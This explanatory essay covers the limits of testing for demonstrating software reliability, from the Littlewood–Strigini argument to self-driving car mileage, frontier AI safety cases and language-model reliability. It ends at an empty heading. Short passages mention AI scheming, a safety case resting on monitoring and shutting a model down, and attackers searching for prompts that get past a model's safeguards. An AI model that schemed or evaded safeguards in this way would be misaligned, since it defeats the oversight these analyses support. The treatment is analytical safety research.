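# Bev Littlewood and the limits of testing in AI assurance

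## What did Littlewood and Strigini show about testing, and what did they not claim?

Bev Littlewood is a statistician and software engineer who studies how reliable computer programs are and how people can know this. He founded the Centre for Software Reliability at City University, London, in 1983 and directed it until 2003. According to his City St George's profile, he sat on the UK's Nuclear Safety Advisory Committee from 1990 to 2005, through a long controversy over the first software-based protection system for a British power reactor.

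Littlewood worked with Lorenzo Strigini, then at a research institute in Pisa, on how much anyone can learn about a program before it goes into service. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), they concluded that the evidence available by then falls far short of supporting the most extreme reliability claims people make for complex software. This is the Littlewood–Strigini argument. Its examples come from aircraft, reactors and trains, but developers of self-driving cars and AI models also rely heavily on testing, and the same limit applies to them.

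### The aviation requirement

Littlewood and Strigini started from a civil aviation target of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation (10⁻⁹ per hour). Other industries had similar targets. A US air traffic control system could be out of action for no more than 3 seconds a year, and a processor for urban trains had to have a failure probability below 10⁻¹² per hour. Littlewood and Strigini called such levels ultra-high dependability.

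Littlewood and Strigini did not think the aviation figure was absurd. If 1,000 aircraft fly for 30 years, a system that just meets the figure still has about a one in ten chance of failing catastrophically somewhere in the fleet, and each aircraft carries many such systems. Strictly speaking, the official figure did not cover software faults, but they saw no good reason for the exemption. They argued that if the number comes from an analysis of the risk to the whole aircraft, it has to cover every kind of failure, including design mistakes.

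All software failures come from design faults. A bearing fails because its metal has worn, but a program does not wear out. It fails when an input exposes a mistake that was there from the beginning. The designer also cannot add a safety margin, as a bridge designer can by using thicker steel than the calculations call for. That margin works because load is an identifiable stress and the bridge responds to it smoothly, so a bridge that holds 100 tonnes will hold 60. A program can handle two neighbouring inputs correctly and fail on the one between them. Because its failures come from particular, non-obvious combinations of events, surviving harsh conditions is weak evidence that it will work in ordinary ones. Building the same functions in hardware usually does not solve the problem, since the design faults come from the complexity of the task.

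### What a failure-free test is worth

Suppose a program runs for t₀ hours under realistic conditions and never fails, which is the best possible test result. What is the chance that it will run another t hours without failing?

The calculation starts from the failure rate, λ, the expected number of failures per hour. If λ is constant, the chance of running for t hours without failure is e^(−λt). Because λ is unknown, a Bayesian assessor assigns probabilities to its possible values before the test (the prior), then uses the test results to update them (the posterior).

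Littlewood and Strigini took a flat prior, which gives every value of λ the same weight. Bayes' theorem multiplies each weight by the probability that a program with that failure rate would have passed the test, e^(−λt₀). High failure rates lose almost all their weight and very low ones keep theirs. Rescaled so that the total is one, the posterior is t₀e^(−λt₀). The last step is to average the chance of survival over it:

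P(no failure in the next t hours) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−λt) · t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. Its chance of lasting 10 more hours is 99%, and of lasting a million more about one in a thousand. For a median life of 10⁹ hours, the assessor needs to see 10⁹ failure-free hours, which is about 114,000 years on a single machine.

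Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA reached a similar conclusion in a 1993 journal paper. In the 1991 conference version, *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, they calculated how long testers would wait, on average, to see one failure of a system that has a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. The wait is over a million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel.

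The flat prior is easy to criticize, and Littlewood and Strigini themselves called it rather unrealistic. They chose it partly because a more common way of representing ignorance fails when the test has produced no failures. A different prior would give a different number, but they argued that disagreements over how to represent ignorance cannot close a gap of several orders of magnitude, and that an assessor who is confident after a short test must have been nearly as confident before it.

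Classical statistics gives much the same result. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, reports that 99% confidence in a mean time to failure of 10,000 hours requires about 46,000 hours of operation without failure, and that a target of 100,000 hours requires about 460,000. At this confidence level the test must be about 4.6 times as long as the target, so a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour requires about 4.6 billion failure-free hours. In the classical sense, 99% confidence means that a system worse than the bound would have less than a 1% chance of passing the test. Bayesian confidence is the assessor's own probability that the claim is true, and with the flat prior the same test happens to make that 99% as well.

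### Why debugging does not close the gap

Real programs rarely pass a long test at the first attempt. When one fails, programmers repair the fault and resume testing. Reliability usually improves along the way, and a statistical model can project the trend, so we might learn more from this history than from a single clean run. Littlewood and Strigini tried such a projection on failure data from a command and control system. These are four of the ten rows in their table, with times in seconds.

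| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated mean time to next failure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 288.8 | 22.1 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 437.5 | 37.0 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776.3 | 54.1 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054.1 | 70.1 |

Between the first row and the last, the mean time to failure grew less than fourfold while the test time grew nearly twelvefold. These figures come from one program and one model, but Littlewood reported the same pattern in every data set that his centre had analysed. The gains shrink because programmers find and remove the faults that cause frequent failures first. The remaining faults are harder to find, and removing them improves reliability less. In data from large IBM systems, about a third of the faults were so rare that each would cause an error only once in about 5,000 years of execution.

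Butler and Finelli extended the same reasoning to the extreme levels, using debugging records from six experimental programs. They assumed a slow system handling one input a minute and tests running a thousand times faster than real use. Finding the last bug keeping each program from a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ would still take between 19 and 66 years.

A repair can also introduce a new fault, and nothing in the earlier history limits how bad that fault might be. Littlewood thought this difficulty was the more serious one for safety-critical systems. The cautious course is to treat the repaired program as new and count only the failure-free hours since the last change, which brings the assessor back to t₀/(t₀ + t) with a smaller t₀.

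### Two misreadings

Some eighteen years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at the paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, an article in a newsletter for safety engineers. They thought the paper's basic message was still valid, but they had two complaints about how people were using it.

Littlewood and Strigini held that the limit on the reliability anyone can demonstrate depends on the system, on the evidence that can be collected about it, and on how much confidence the decision calls for. They thought it would be "absurd" to say that a shutdown system of a few lines of code and a national air traffic control network share a limit. Yet many who cited their 1993 paper, including some who agreed with it, credited it with a fixed numerical ceiling, often a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. (That measure suits a system that acts only when called on,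 such as a reactor's emergency shutdown.) The misreading may have started with the paper's mention of a British nuclear guideline under which nobody could assume better than 10⁻⁴ for safety-critical software, but Littlewood and Strigini cited the guideline as one industry's way of avoiding extreme requirements.

A modest reliability claim succeeded at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The original target for its software-based primary protection system was a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻⁴. Littlewood recounts that experts judged the evidence good enough only for 10⁻³, and that a review of the whole plant's safety case found this was enough. A separate hard-wired system backed up the software. Supporting 10⁻³ with 99% confidence takes about 4,600 failure-free demands, which is feasible, and statistical testing did eventually support the claim.

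The other complaint concerned certification. DO-178B, the aviation industry's software standard at the time, specified how to develop and check critical software but set no failure rate for it, on the ground that no available method could justify one. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini had objected that the industry wanted a very low failure probability, could not prove it, and so would adopt "some other, insufficient method of certification". By 2011 people were quoting them to defend the standard, arguing that it was right not to require 10⁻⁹ if nobody could demonstrate it.

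Littlewood and Strigini argued that good practice is a sensible way to pursue reliability but does not guarantee it, and that hardly anyone had collected data on how often it succeeds. They saw three honest options: deploy the system and admit that confidence is limited, don't deploy it, or set a less demanding requirement, at least for its early years in service. The last is a political decision about acceptable risk, and they wanted people to treat it openly as one.

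They also did not claim that complex software must be unreliable. Some systems have shown very high reliability over years of use. The argument is about what anyone can justifiably believe about a system's reliability before it has been used for that long.

### Do probabilities apply to design faults at all?

Some engineers reject the calculation at its first step. They argue that a program is deterministic, doing the same thing whenever it gets the same input in the same circumstances, so it is either right or wrong and has no failure rate. Tudor (2015) made this argument in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, and complained that the contrary view was costing industry and taxpayers money. He was answering a message from the day before in which Littlewood accepted that programs are deterministic but argued that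 the times of failure are still uncertain, because nobody knows when the outside world will next supply an input that triggers a fault. Littlewood's argument seems decisive against this version of the objection, but Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas (2024) were still arguing against the inference from determinism nine years later, in *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software*.

In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini answered a more practical worry, held by engineers they respected, that figures for design faults are unobtainable and tempt people to fool themselves. They replied that the doubt remains whether or not anyone puts a number on it. Assumptions may be wrong and evidence may be faulty, so nobody can be certain that a reliability claim is true, and probability allows an assessor to treat these sources of doubt together. Even the dispute over which development practices are best depends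 on how often systems that pass each kind of scrutiny later have accidents. They considered it a benefit of the method that the calculation can show when there is little ground for confidence before deployment.

The fullest statement of the opposing case came later, in Daniels and Tudor's *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (2022). They attack the assumption that a program has the same chance of success each time it runs, which is a narrower objection than "probability does not apply". Most programs keep a memory of earlier runs. One with a counter that overflows may work 65,535 times in a row and fail on the next run. A program that mishandles 29 February could start on 1 March 2016, run for 35,040 hours without trouble, and fail on 29 February 2020. Daniels and Tudor accept that the assumption may hold for a simple interlock with no memory, but argue that elsewhere it makes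 test results and service history look better than they are.

This does not weaken the Littlewood–Strigini argument and, if anything, strengthens it. Daniels and Tudor agree that testing cannot establish ultra-high dependability. If they are right about the models, t₀/(t₀ + t) is too high, and a test without failures proves even less. Butler and Finelli had already noted that a failure probability that changes over time would require more testing.

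In *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, Littlewood and Strigini (2022) accepted that the simple model does not suit every system and pointed to more general models. They defended the simple model for reactor protection, where demands may come a year apart. They also described a test that leaves out relevant dates as a textbook mistake.

The sharper disagreement is over what should replace the statistics. Daniels and Tudor point out that in nearly 30 years no airliner was lost in passenger service because software developed to DO-178B failed to meet its requirements. They exclude the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes because, on their account, the software met its requirements and the requirements were wrong. Those crashes would count under a target that covers every design fault. Littlewood and Strigini agreed that the aviation record is extraordinary, but a record of past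 success is statistical evidence, and it came from massive use. To show that compliance makes the next aircraft safe before it flies, Daniels and Tudor would have to show that most earlier systems achieved 10⁻⁹ and that the standard was the reason, and then establish how probable another success is.

The objectors are right, however, that the model's conditions are hard to check. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that a proper trial begins from a known state, with memory reset, and that no test supports conclusions about inputs outside the range it covered. This answers the objections about the counter and the leap day, provided the assessor knows that the program depends on them. Ladkin concedes that an assessor may not know about such a dependency, and describes a trial in the North Sea in which investigators jammed the GPS signal around a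 ship and its radar stopped working. The manufacturer told them that the radar did not use GPS, but a small component inside it used GPS for timing.

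## How is the result used for self-driving cars and AI safety cases?

In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016), two researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, asked how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. They concluded that developers could not establish this by test-driving alone. Their reasoning is close to the Littlewood–Strigini argument, but they seem to have reached it independently. Neither the RAND report nor the journal version cites Littlewood or Strigini, and the basic formula comes from a reliability engineering textbook.

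### The miles a test would need

American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock took this as the benchmark. If a car's chance of a fatality in any one mile is F, its reliability R is 1 − F, and its chance of driving n miles without a fatality is Rⁿ. A tester who wants confidence C needs a distance so long that a car no better than the benchmark would have at most a 1 − C chance of getting through it. That distance is

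n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

For C = 95% and R = 0.9999999891, n is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far. At 99% confidence, n rises to about 420 million miles. At 50%, which the car industry sometimes accepts for components, it falls to about 64 million.

This target is much less strict than aviation's. At 25 miles per hour, the human fatality rate is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, about 270 times the rate that the aviation requirement allows. Even so, a test fleet cannot practically drive enough miles to show that it meets the target.

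The 275 million miles are also a best case, because they have to pass without a single death. A car exactly as safe as a human driver has only a 5% chance of managing that, and a car 20% safer has about a 9% chance. A realistic test therefore has to allow for deaths. To estimate the fatality rate to within 20%, a tester needs to see about 96 deaths, which at the human rate takes 8.8 billion miles. Suppose instead that the car really is 20% safer and the tester wants to show that it is safer than human drivers. About 5 billion miles would give an even chance of detecting the difference at 95% confidence, and raising that chance to 80% takes 11 billion. These are Kalra and Paddock's results for deaths, injuries and crashes:

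| What the test should show, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no worse than human, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than human, if it is really 20% lower (80% chance of detection) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

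The flat prior of 1993 leads to the same first figure. After t₀ miles without a death, it gives a probability of 1 − e^(−b·t₀) that the fatality rate is below b. If t₀ is 275 million miles and b is the human fatality rate, that probability is 95%. But the probability of driving another t miles without a death is t₀/(t₀ + t), so the same assessor gives the car only an even chance of driving another 275 million miles without one.

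The two results are compatible. Human drivers would have about three deaths over 275 million miles, so self-driving cars could have one and still be safer. That distance is short for a whole country, though. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, so together they cover 275 million miles in less than an hour.

Littlewood's colleagues, including Strigini and Xingyu Zhao, later applied conservative Bayesian inference to the road testing of self-driving cars. This method relies only on the prior beliefs that an assessor can justify.

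### Counting crashes instead of deaths

Peter Bishop, chief scientist at the safety consultancy Adelard, suggested that deaths might be the wrong thing to count. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Bishop (2016) pointed out that seat belts and air bags stop many crashes from becoming fatal, and that driverless cars will still have them. Bishop used RAND's graph to estimate that a test that counted crashes instead would need 1 million miles, which 100 cars could cover in a year at 10,000 miles each. RAND's table gives 1.6 million miles, which is still feasible.

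However, the figure assumes a fleet that never crashes. Google's test cars had 11 crashes in about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015, though seven were too minor to require reporting to the authorities. For a fleet that does crash, the more relevant figure is the 65 million miles needed to show a 20% improvement, or about three years of driving for RAND's 100 cars. The human benchmark is also uncertain because many crashes go unreported. Kalra and Paddock's adjusted estimate of the human rate is 382 crashes per 100 million miles, about double the reported figure, which would make the same driverless record look much better by comparison.

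A low crash rate also does not establish a low death rate. Human drivers have about 174 reported crashes for every death, and Bishop's proposal works as a substitute only if driverless cars have a similar ratio. If they crashed half as often but each crash was three times as likely to kill, deaths would rise by half. Seat belts and air bags are a good reason to expect a similar ratio for people inside the car, but they don't protect pedestrians and cyclists. A claim about deaths therefore needs either an argument about how crashes become fatal or data from many more miles of driving.

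### Evidence that arrives after deployment

RAND's fleet of 100 cars was larger than any that Kalra and Paddock knew of in 2016. A commercial service can collect miles much faster. At the speed and hours RAND assumed, 2,000 cars would cover 275 million miles in under eight months, but 11 billion miles would still take 26 years.

By then, passengers and everyone else on the road have already been exposed to the risk. The mileage can justify keeping the cars in service or adding more of them, but it could not have justified the original decision to deploy them, which is the subject of the Littlewood–Strigini argument. Kalra and Paddock expected this and recommended pilot studies, with developers, insurers, government and consumers sharing the liability, and rules that regulators would revise as evidence came in. This is close to one of the options Littlewood and Strigini considered honest,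 a less demanding requirement for a system's early years in service.

Test mileage is also evidence only about the version of the car that drove it and the conditions it drove in. In the journal version, Kalra and Paddock noted that if 10% of human driving happens in snow, 10% of the test miles should be driven in snow too. They added that developers will improve a car during a test lasting several years, so proving the final version safe may take even more driving.

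Phil Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, considers this a serious weakness. Koopman (2025) warned in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that every software update, perhaps every week, and every change in the environment where the cars operate could invalidate the earlier experience. The imaginary fleet of 2,000 cars would drive about 8.4 million miles in a week. Human drivers would average about 0.09 deaths over that distance, so a week without a death is almost no evidence that the cars are safe.

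The cautious rule for repaired programs requires counting miles from zero again after every update. This is very strict, since most updates probably change little that matters, but nobody can tell from the miles driven before an update whether it is one of those.

Human crash rates vary a great deal with conditions, so the comparison with human drivers also depends on the baseline chosen. Koopman points out that companies have an incentive to choose a flattering one, for instance by comparing their cars' record on easy roads with a human average that includes dangerous ones. Koopman also argues that the overall rate is not all that matters, because a fleet could have fewer deaths in total while putting some people at greater risk than before.

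### Safety cases for frontier AI

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have borrowed the safety case from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK's AI Security Institute adopted a research agenda on them in 2024. Some researchers writing about these cases build on Littlewood's work, and others encounter similar difficulties without drawing on it.

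The closest connection is through Robin Bloomfield, who works at Littlewood's university, and John Rushby of SRI International, a research institute in California. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), they use the rule that a system that has run for n hours without failure has about an even chance of running another n without failure. The pages they cite for this rule are consistent with the 1993 paper. In a 2025 revision, they added to their summary that testing alone is insufficient.

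Bloomfield and Rushby's main concern is that traditional safety engineering requires almost complete knowledge of how a critical component behaves, which they consider infeasible for AI. In other software, knowledge of the design can make up for some of what testing cannot show. If nobody understands the component, the safety case has to rely more on testing.

In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby later applied the same approach to AI developers' own frameworks for managing risk, drawing on safety engineering for systems such as aircraft flight controls. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they objected that as systems contain more AI, people shift their focus from using AI safely to making the AI itself safe, when the shift should go the other way. The distinction affects how much testing has to prove. At Sizewell B, a modest claim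 about the software was enough because the software had a separate backup system.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) also cite the 1993 paper, but to support their doubts about formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that software meets a specification. They criticize testing on other grounds, objecting that frontier safety cases tend to treat a model as safe to release because its developer tested it and found no problem. They argue that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions throughout their development, and that testing is only one of many steps.

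The Littlewood–Strigini argument supports the complaint about testing. It gives less support for relying on good development practice instead, because Littlewood and Strigini also held that such practice does not guarantee a reliable product. Aviation at least has decades of service history, but frontier AI developers have no comparable record linking how they build models to how safe the models turn out to be.

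*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses Assurance 2.0, a method that Bloomfield and Rushby developed, to examine how confident anyone could be in a frontier AI safety case. It does not cite Littlewood. Its example is part of a published template for arguing that a model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. Nobody can test a model for attack methods that nobody yet understands, so the template relies on the developer noticing a new kind of attack after release and taking the model offline within seven days. That allows one day for monitoring to detect the attack, five for staff to update the safety case, and one for the developer to shut the model down.

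Barrett and colleagues gave these three claims illustrative probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8, and assigned four more to the reasoning that connects them. Multiplying all seven gives an overall confidence of 0.2. A more cautious method adds up the doubts (one minus each probability) and subtracts the total from one. Here the doubts add up to more than one, so the result is zero. To reach 95% overall by either method, each of the seven probabilities would need to be about 99.3%. Since this was a small part of a much larger argument, Barrett and colleagues thought that confidence in a complete case could easily drop very low, even to zero.

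The zero is a lower limit, so it means that the method cannot guarantee any confidence, not that the safety claim is false. The arithmetic can also give a careful argument a low score. If an author splits an argument into a hundred steps to make each one easier to check, and each step is 99% certain, the argument scores 37% by multiplication and zero by adding doubts. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that several independent lines of argument for the same claim could raise the total. They agree with Bloomfield and Rushby that the numbers are more useful for comparing versions of a case than as absolute values.

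The resemblance to the Littlewood–Strigini argument is therefore loose. Both calculations require very high confidence in things that nobody has had much chance to observe, but only Littlewood and Strigini's is about testing. They calculated what a record of operation shows about a failure rate, whereas Barrett and colleagues calculated how doubts combine in an argument whose inputs are mostly expert judgements.

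### Can a language model have a constant failure rate?

Xingyu Zhao, who has published with Littlewood and draws on his other work, applies software reliability theory more directly to language models. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) argues that the theory's concepts still hold but the modelling becomes much harder.

Zhao's example is a customer-support assistant that answers questions about bills. Before releasing it, a company might require 95% confidence, in the classical sense, that fewer than 2.5% of conversations would end in a serious failure, such as materially wrong advice or the disclosure of private account details. By the formula that RAND used, 119 conversations without such a failure would be enough. Showing with the same confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million conversations. Testing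 can therefore support a modest claim about a language model, provided that every conversation is an independent trial with the same chance of failure. That condition is much harder to defend for a language model than for a reactor's shutdown system.

One difficulty is that the service keeps changing. Its behaviour depends on the model, the company's instructions, the documents it can retrieve, and the filters around it. Zhao cites research that found substantial differences between versions of ChatGPT only months apart.

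Changes to frontier models can also directly weaken the safety case. Google DeepMind has published a case arguing that its model lacks the abilities needed for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers do not share. External reviewers warned in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) that the developer would be working to introduce many of the capabilities that could undermine the argument. They wanted the case to explain what behaviour would invalidate it and to justify how long it would remain valid.

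According to the reviewers, if a model stays below an alert threshold for a dangerous capability, the company also assumes that models developed before the next regular round of testing will stay below the critical level. The threshold is meant to leave a margin, but whether that margin is wide enough depends on how fast capabilities grow between rounds, which a failure-free test of the earlier model does not measure. Under the cautious rule for repaired software, the later model would count as a new program.

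A failure rate also applies only to a particular pattern of use, which engineers call the system's operational profile. In one evaluation that Zhao describes, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. A user whose questions were nine-tenths of the first kind would see it fail about 13% of the time, and a user with the opposite mix about 41%. An average failure rate across all users may therefore be accurate for very few of them. The format of a prompt can matter too. When researchers changed the format without changing the meaning, the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an older model from Meta, differed by up to 76 percentage points.

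Conversations are not always independent either. Earlier answers affect later questions, and many users may receive answers based on the same faulty document. Zhao warns that 2,000 responses can then contain much less information than 2,000 independent trials, so the calculated confidence will be too high.

Adversaries cause a different problem, because the reliability calculation assumes that demands arrive in the proportions of normal use, while an attacker looks for the faults. Suppose that one prompt in a million gets past a model's safeguards. Ordinary users might rarely send such a prompt, but someone who tried a million prompts at random would have a 63% chance of finding one, and a deliberate search should do better. Once the attacker shares it, other people can reuse it, so the original rate no longer predicts how often the safeguards will fail. Zhao separates security from reliability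 partly for this reason, and holds that reliability evidence can support a security argument only alongside a threat analysis.

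## Can simulation or earlier evidence reduce the testing needed?

Most of the 275 million miles in RAND's calculation would be uneventful, so a tester would learn very little from them. A simulator can skip them and present one emergency after another. If a car crashes in 1% of these emergencies, the tester still has to convert that figure into a crash rate for real driving, where emergencies are much rarer.

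### Making dangerous situations more frequent

Importance sampling is a statistical method for doing this. Suppose another car cuts in dangerously on one drive in 100,000, and the self-driving car crashes in 1% of these cases and at no other time. It then crashes once in 10 million drives, so ordinary simulation would need about 10 million runs to produce a single crash. The tester instead stages a cut-in on every second run. This makes cut-ins 50,000 times as common as on the road, so the tester counts each crash as 1/50,000 of a crash. Out of 10,000 runs, about 5,000 contain a cut-in and 50 end in a crash. Those 50 count as 0.001 of a crash in 10,000 runs, or one in 10 million, which is the correct rate.

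If a situation x has probability P(x) on the road and Q(x) in the simulator, a crash in that situation gets the weight P(x)/Q(x). The reduction in testing depends on choosing Q well. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) bases Q on how often human drivers make each manoeuvre, multiplied by the estimated chance that it would cause a crash. Its simulator changes the behaviour of one nearby vehicle and leaves the rest of the traffic natural.

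*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) illustrates the speed-up with a simulated car that follows another and has to brake in time. Collisions come from a small set of starting conditions that ordinary random sampling is likely to miss. On a logarithmic scale, the error fell with a slope of about −0.5 as the number of runs grew under ordinary sampling, and about −1 under importance sampling. At those rates, cutting the error to a tenth takes 100 times as many runs with ordinary sampling but only 10 times as many with importance sampling.

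That example treats the cars as simple points. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports tests of related methods on a commercial self-driving truck system. The methods found rare failures, while ordinary simulation found none. Finding these failures helps engineers fix them, but it does not show an assessor how often they would happen on the road.

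For that, the assessor needs P(x), which comes from a model of traffic. If cut-ins are ten times as common as the model assumes, the estimated crash rate is ten times too low, and more runs will not correct it. A danger missing from the model never comes up in the simulation. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a developer who turns an acceptable accident rate into a required test distance must argue that the tests sufficiently cover both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. Unknown scenarios are especially hard to cover in a simulator, because someone has to program what happens there.

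### Doubt about the simulator

In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini accepted that faster and cheaper computers had made far more testing feasible than in 1993. But they argued that other doubts then limit the claim, such as whether the test harness and the test oracle are completely trustworthy. The harness feeds the software its inputs, and the oracle decides whether the software responded correctly. If an oracle cannot recognize a certain kind of mistake, running more tests will not reveal it.

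Littlewood and four colleagues also worked out how much a small doubt can matter. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) start with an expert who has doubt x that a system's probability of failure on demand is below y, and who cannot say anything more precise. In the least favourable case consistent with this, the system fails with probability y if the claim is true and fails every time if it is false. The average is

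(1 − x) · y + x · 1 = x + y − xy

Suppose a very long simulation supports a bound of 10⁻⁸ per demand, but the assessor has a 1% doubt about the simulator. The worst case is then just over 0.01, a million times the bound. Running the simulation until it supports 10⁻¹² would make almost no difference. To get a result close to 10⁻⁸, the assessor would have to reduce the doubt to about 10⁻⁸ as well.

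This worst case is extreme, because a system tested in a flawed simulator will not usually fail every time in reality. A little real operation is enough to rule that out. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, an expert is 99% sure that the failure probability is below 0.0005. The worst-case failure probability is 0.0105 before any testing and 0.00057 after 50 demands without a failure.

By the same method, the assessor with the 1% doubt would need about 370,000 failure-free demands in the real world to bring the worst case down to 2 × 10⁻⁸. An assessor with a flat prior would need about 50 million to reach the same figure. Simulation can therefore save much real testing if the assessor can justify being 99% sure of the simulation.

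The right percentage is hard to know. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), a group that includes Strigini but not Littlewood, took up this problem in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*. In scenario-based testing, developers put a car through dangerous situations they have chosen, often in a simulator. Zhao and colleagues object that developers have no sound rule for when to stop, and that passing every scenario on a list does not show how often the car will crash. To estimate that, a tester needs to know how likely the car is to fail in each type of scenario and how often that type occurs in real driving.

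They also show that testing chosen scenarios is not always better at finding faults than sampling real driving at random. Suppose a tester divides the runs equally among 100 types of scenario, and a fault appears in only one of them. If that type makes up 0.1% of real driving, it gets ten times as many tests as it would under random sampling. If it makes up 20%, it gets only a twentieth as many.

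Zhao and colleagues propose checking a simulator by comparing its results with results from the road. In their example, 500 road scenarios produce 17 near misses (3.4%) and 2,000 simulated ones produce 45 (2.25%). The tester wants 95% confidence that the simulated and road estimates differ by less than two percentage points, but gets only 83%. After improvements to the simulator, 2,000 new runs produce 58 near misses (2.9%) and it passes. With another 50,000 runs, the tester can estimate the simulated rate to within 0.15 points, but that rate may still differ from the road rate by up to the two points the check allowed.

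The check does not work for events as rare as deaths. A small sample of real driving will usually contain none, so a simulator that wrongly predicts none will agree with it and pass. Zhao and colleagues recognize this problem and say that trust in a simulator also has to come from evidence about its physical models and the quality of its development. An assessor would have to build that evidence into a prior.

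### How strong does the prior have to be?

In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini examined how much a strong prior could contribute. They replaced the flat prior with a family of priors that has two adjustable numbers, a and b. After t₀ failure-free hours, the chance of surviving another t hours is

((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ

Setting a = 1 and b = 0 gives the flat-prior result. They then considered a required median time to failure of 10⁶ hours and a test of only 10³ hours. One prior that meets the requirement after this test has a = 0.11 and b = 837.2. Setting t₀ to zero in the formula shows that, before the test, an assessor with this prior already gave the system a 45.8% chance of surviving 10⁶ hours. The test raised that chance only to 50%. In another of their examples, the chance before the test was 49.9%.

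Such a strong prior belief could still be reasonable if good evidence supported it, such as the past record of the method used to develop the software. Suppose a method has produced n systems and every one met its reliability requirement. If the assessor initially knows nothing about the method's success rate, the probability that the next system will also meet its requirement is (n + 1)/(n + 2). This probability is 92% after 10 successes and 99% after 98.

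Littlewood and Strigini thought even this was probably optimistic. The formula treats each project as an independent trial with the same chance of success, but a new product may differ from the old ones in some important way. Data on how often methods succeed were also scarce, and confirming that a single system achieved ultra-high dependability takes an enormous amount of operation. They accepted that a good record followed by a long failure-free test justifies more confidence than either alone, but did not expect a dramatic improvement.

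### How 275 million miles can become 69 million

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues, 2020) applies conservative Bayesian inference to RAND's problem. Littlewood was not a co-author.

Their assessor makes one main statement before the road test, rather than specifying a whole prior: "I am θ sure that this car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver." The human fatality rate is p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile, so the car's target is ε = 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰. Many priors fit this statement, and the method uses the one that leaves the assessor least confident after the test. If there are no deaths, that prior puts probability θ on a rate of exactly ε and the remaining 1 − θ on a rate barely above p, because a car only just worse than a human driver is the hardest kind of unsafe car to detect by testing.

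The chance of driving n miles without a death is very nearly e^(−εn) for the good car and e^(−pn) for the bad one. Bayes' theorem then gives the confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver:

θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)]

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives

n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

| Confidence before the test that the car is 100 times safer | Fatality-free miles for 95% confidence that it is as safe as a human driver |
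|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 49% | about 275 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

The 10% and 90% rows are Zhao and colleagues' examples, and the other two follow from the formula. RAND's 275 million miles would suit an assessor who thinks there is about a 50% chance that the car has met its target.

The 69 million miles raise the assessor's confidence only from 90% to 95%. In RAND's classical sense of confidence, the same distance gives 53%. The assessor therefore had most of the final confidence before the car went on the road, and the calculation is only as reliable as the evidence for that 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that some of this evidence could come from simulation and from verifying simple backup systems that can stop the car. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had by then simulated more than 10 billion miles and driven more than 20 million on real roads. But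 an assessor who relies on the simulated miles also has to allow for doubt about the simulator.

The advantage disappears if the test includes deaths. Zhao and colleagues considered a test with 43 deaths, about the number expected in the 5 billion miles that RAND's method requires to show a 20% improvement on human drivers. An assessor who was 90% sure beforehand that the car was 100 times safer than a human driver would need 79 billion miles to show the same improvement. The deaths would be very unlikely if the car were that safe, so in the least favourable case they greatly weaken the assessor's original belief. Zhao and colleagues' method also never supports a claim better than the original target of ε, however far the car drives.

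### Carrying evidence over to a new version

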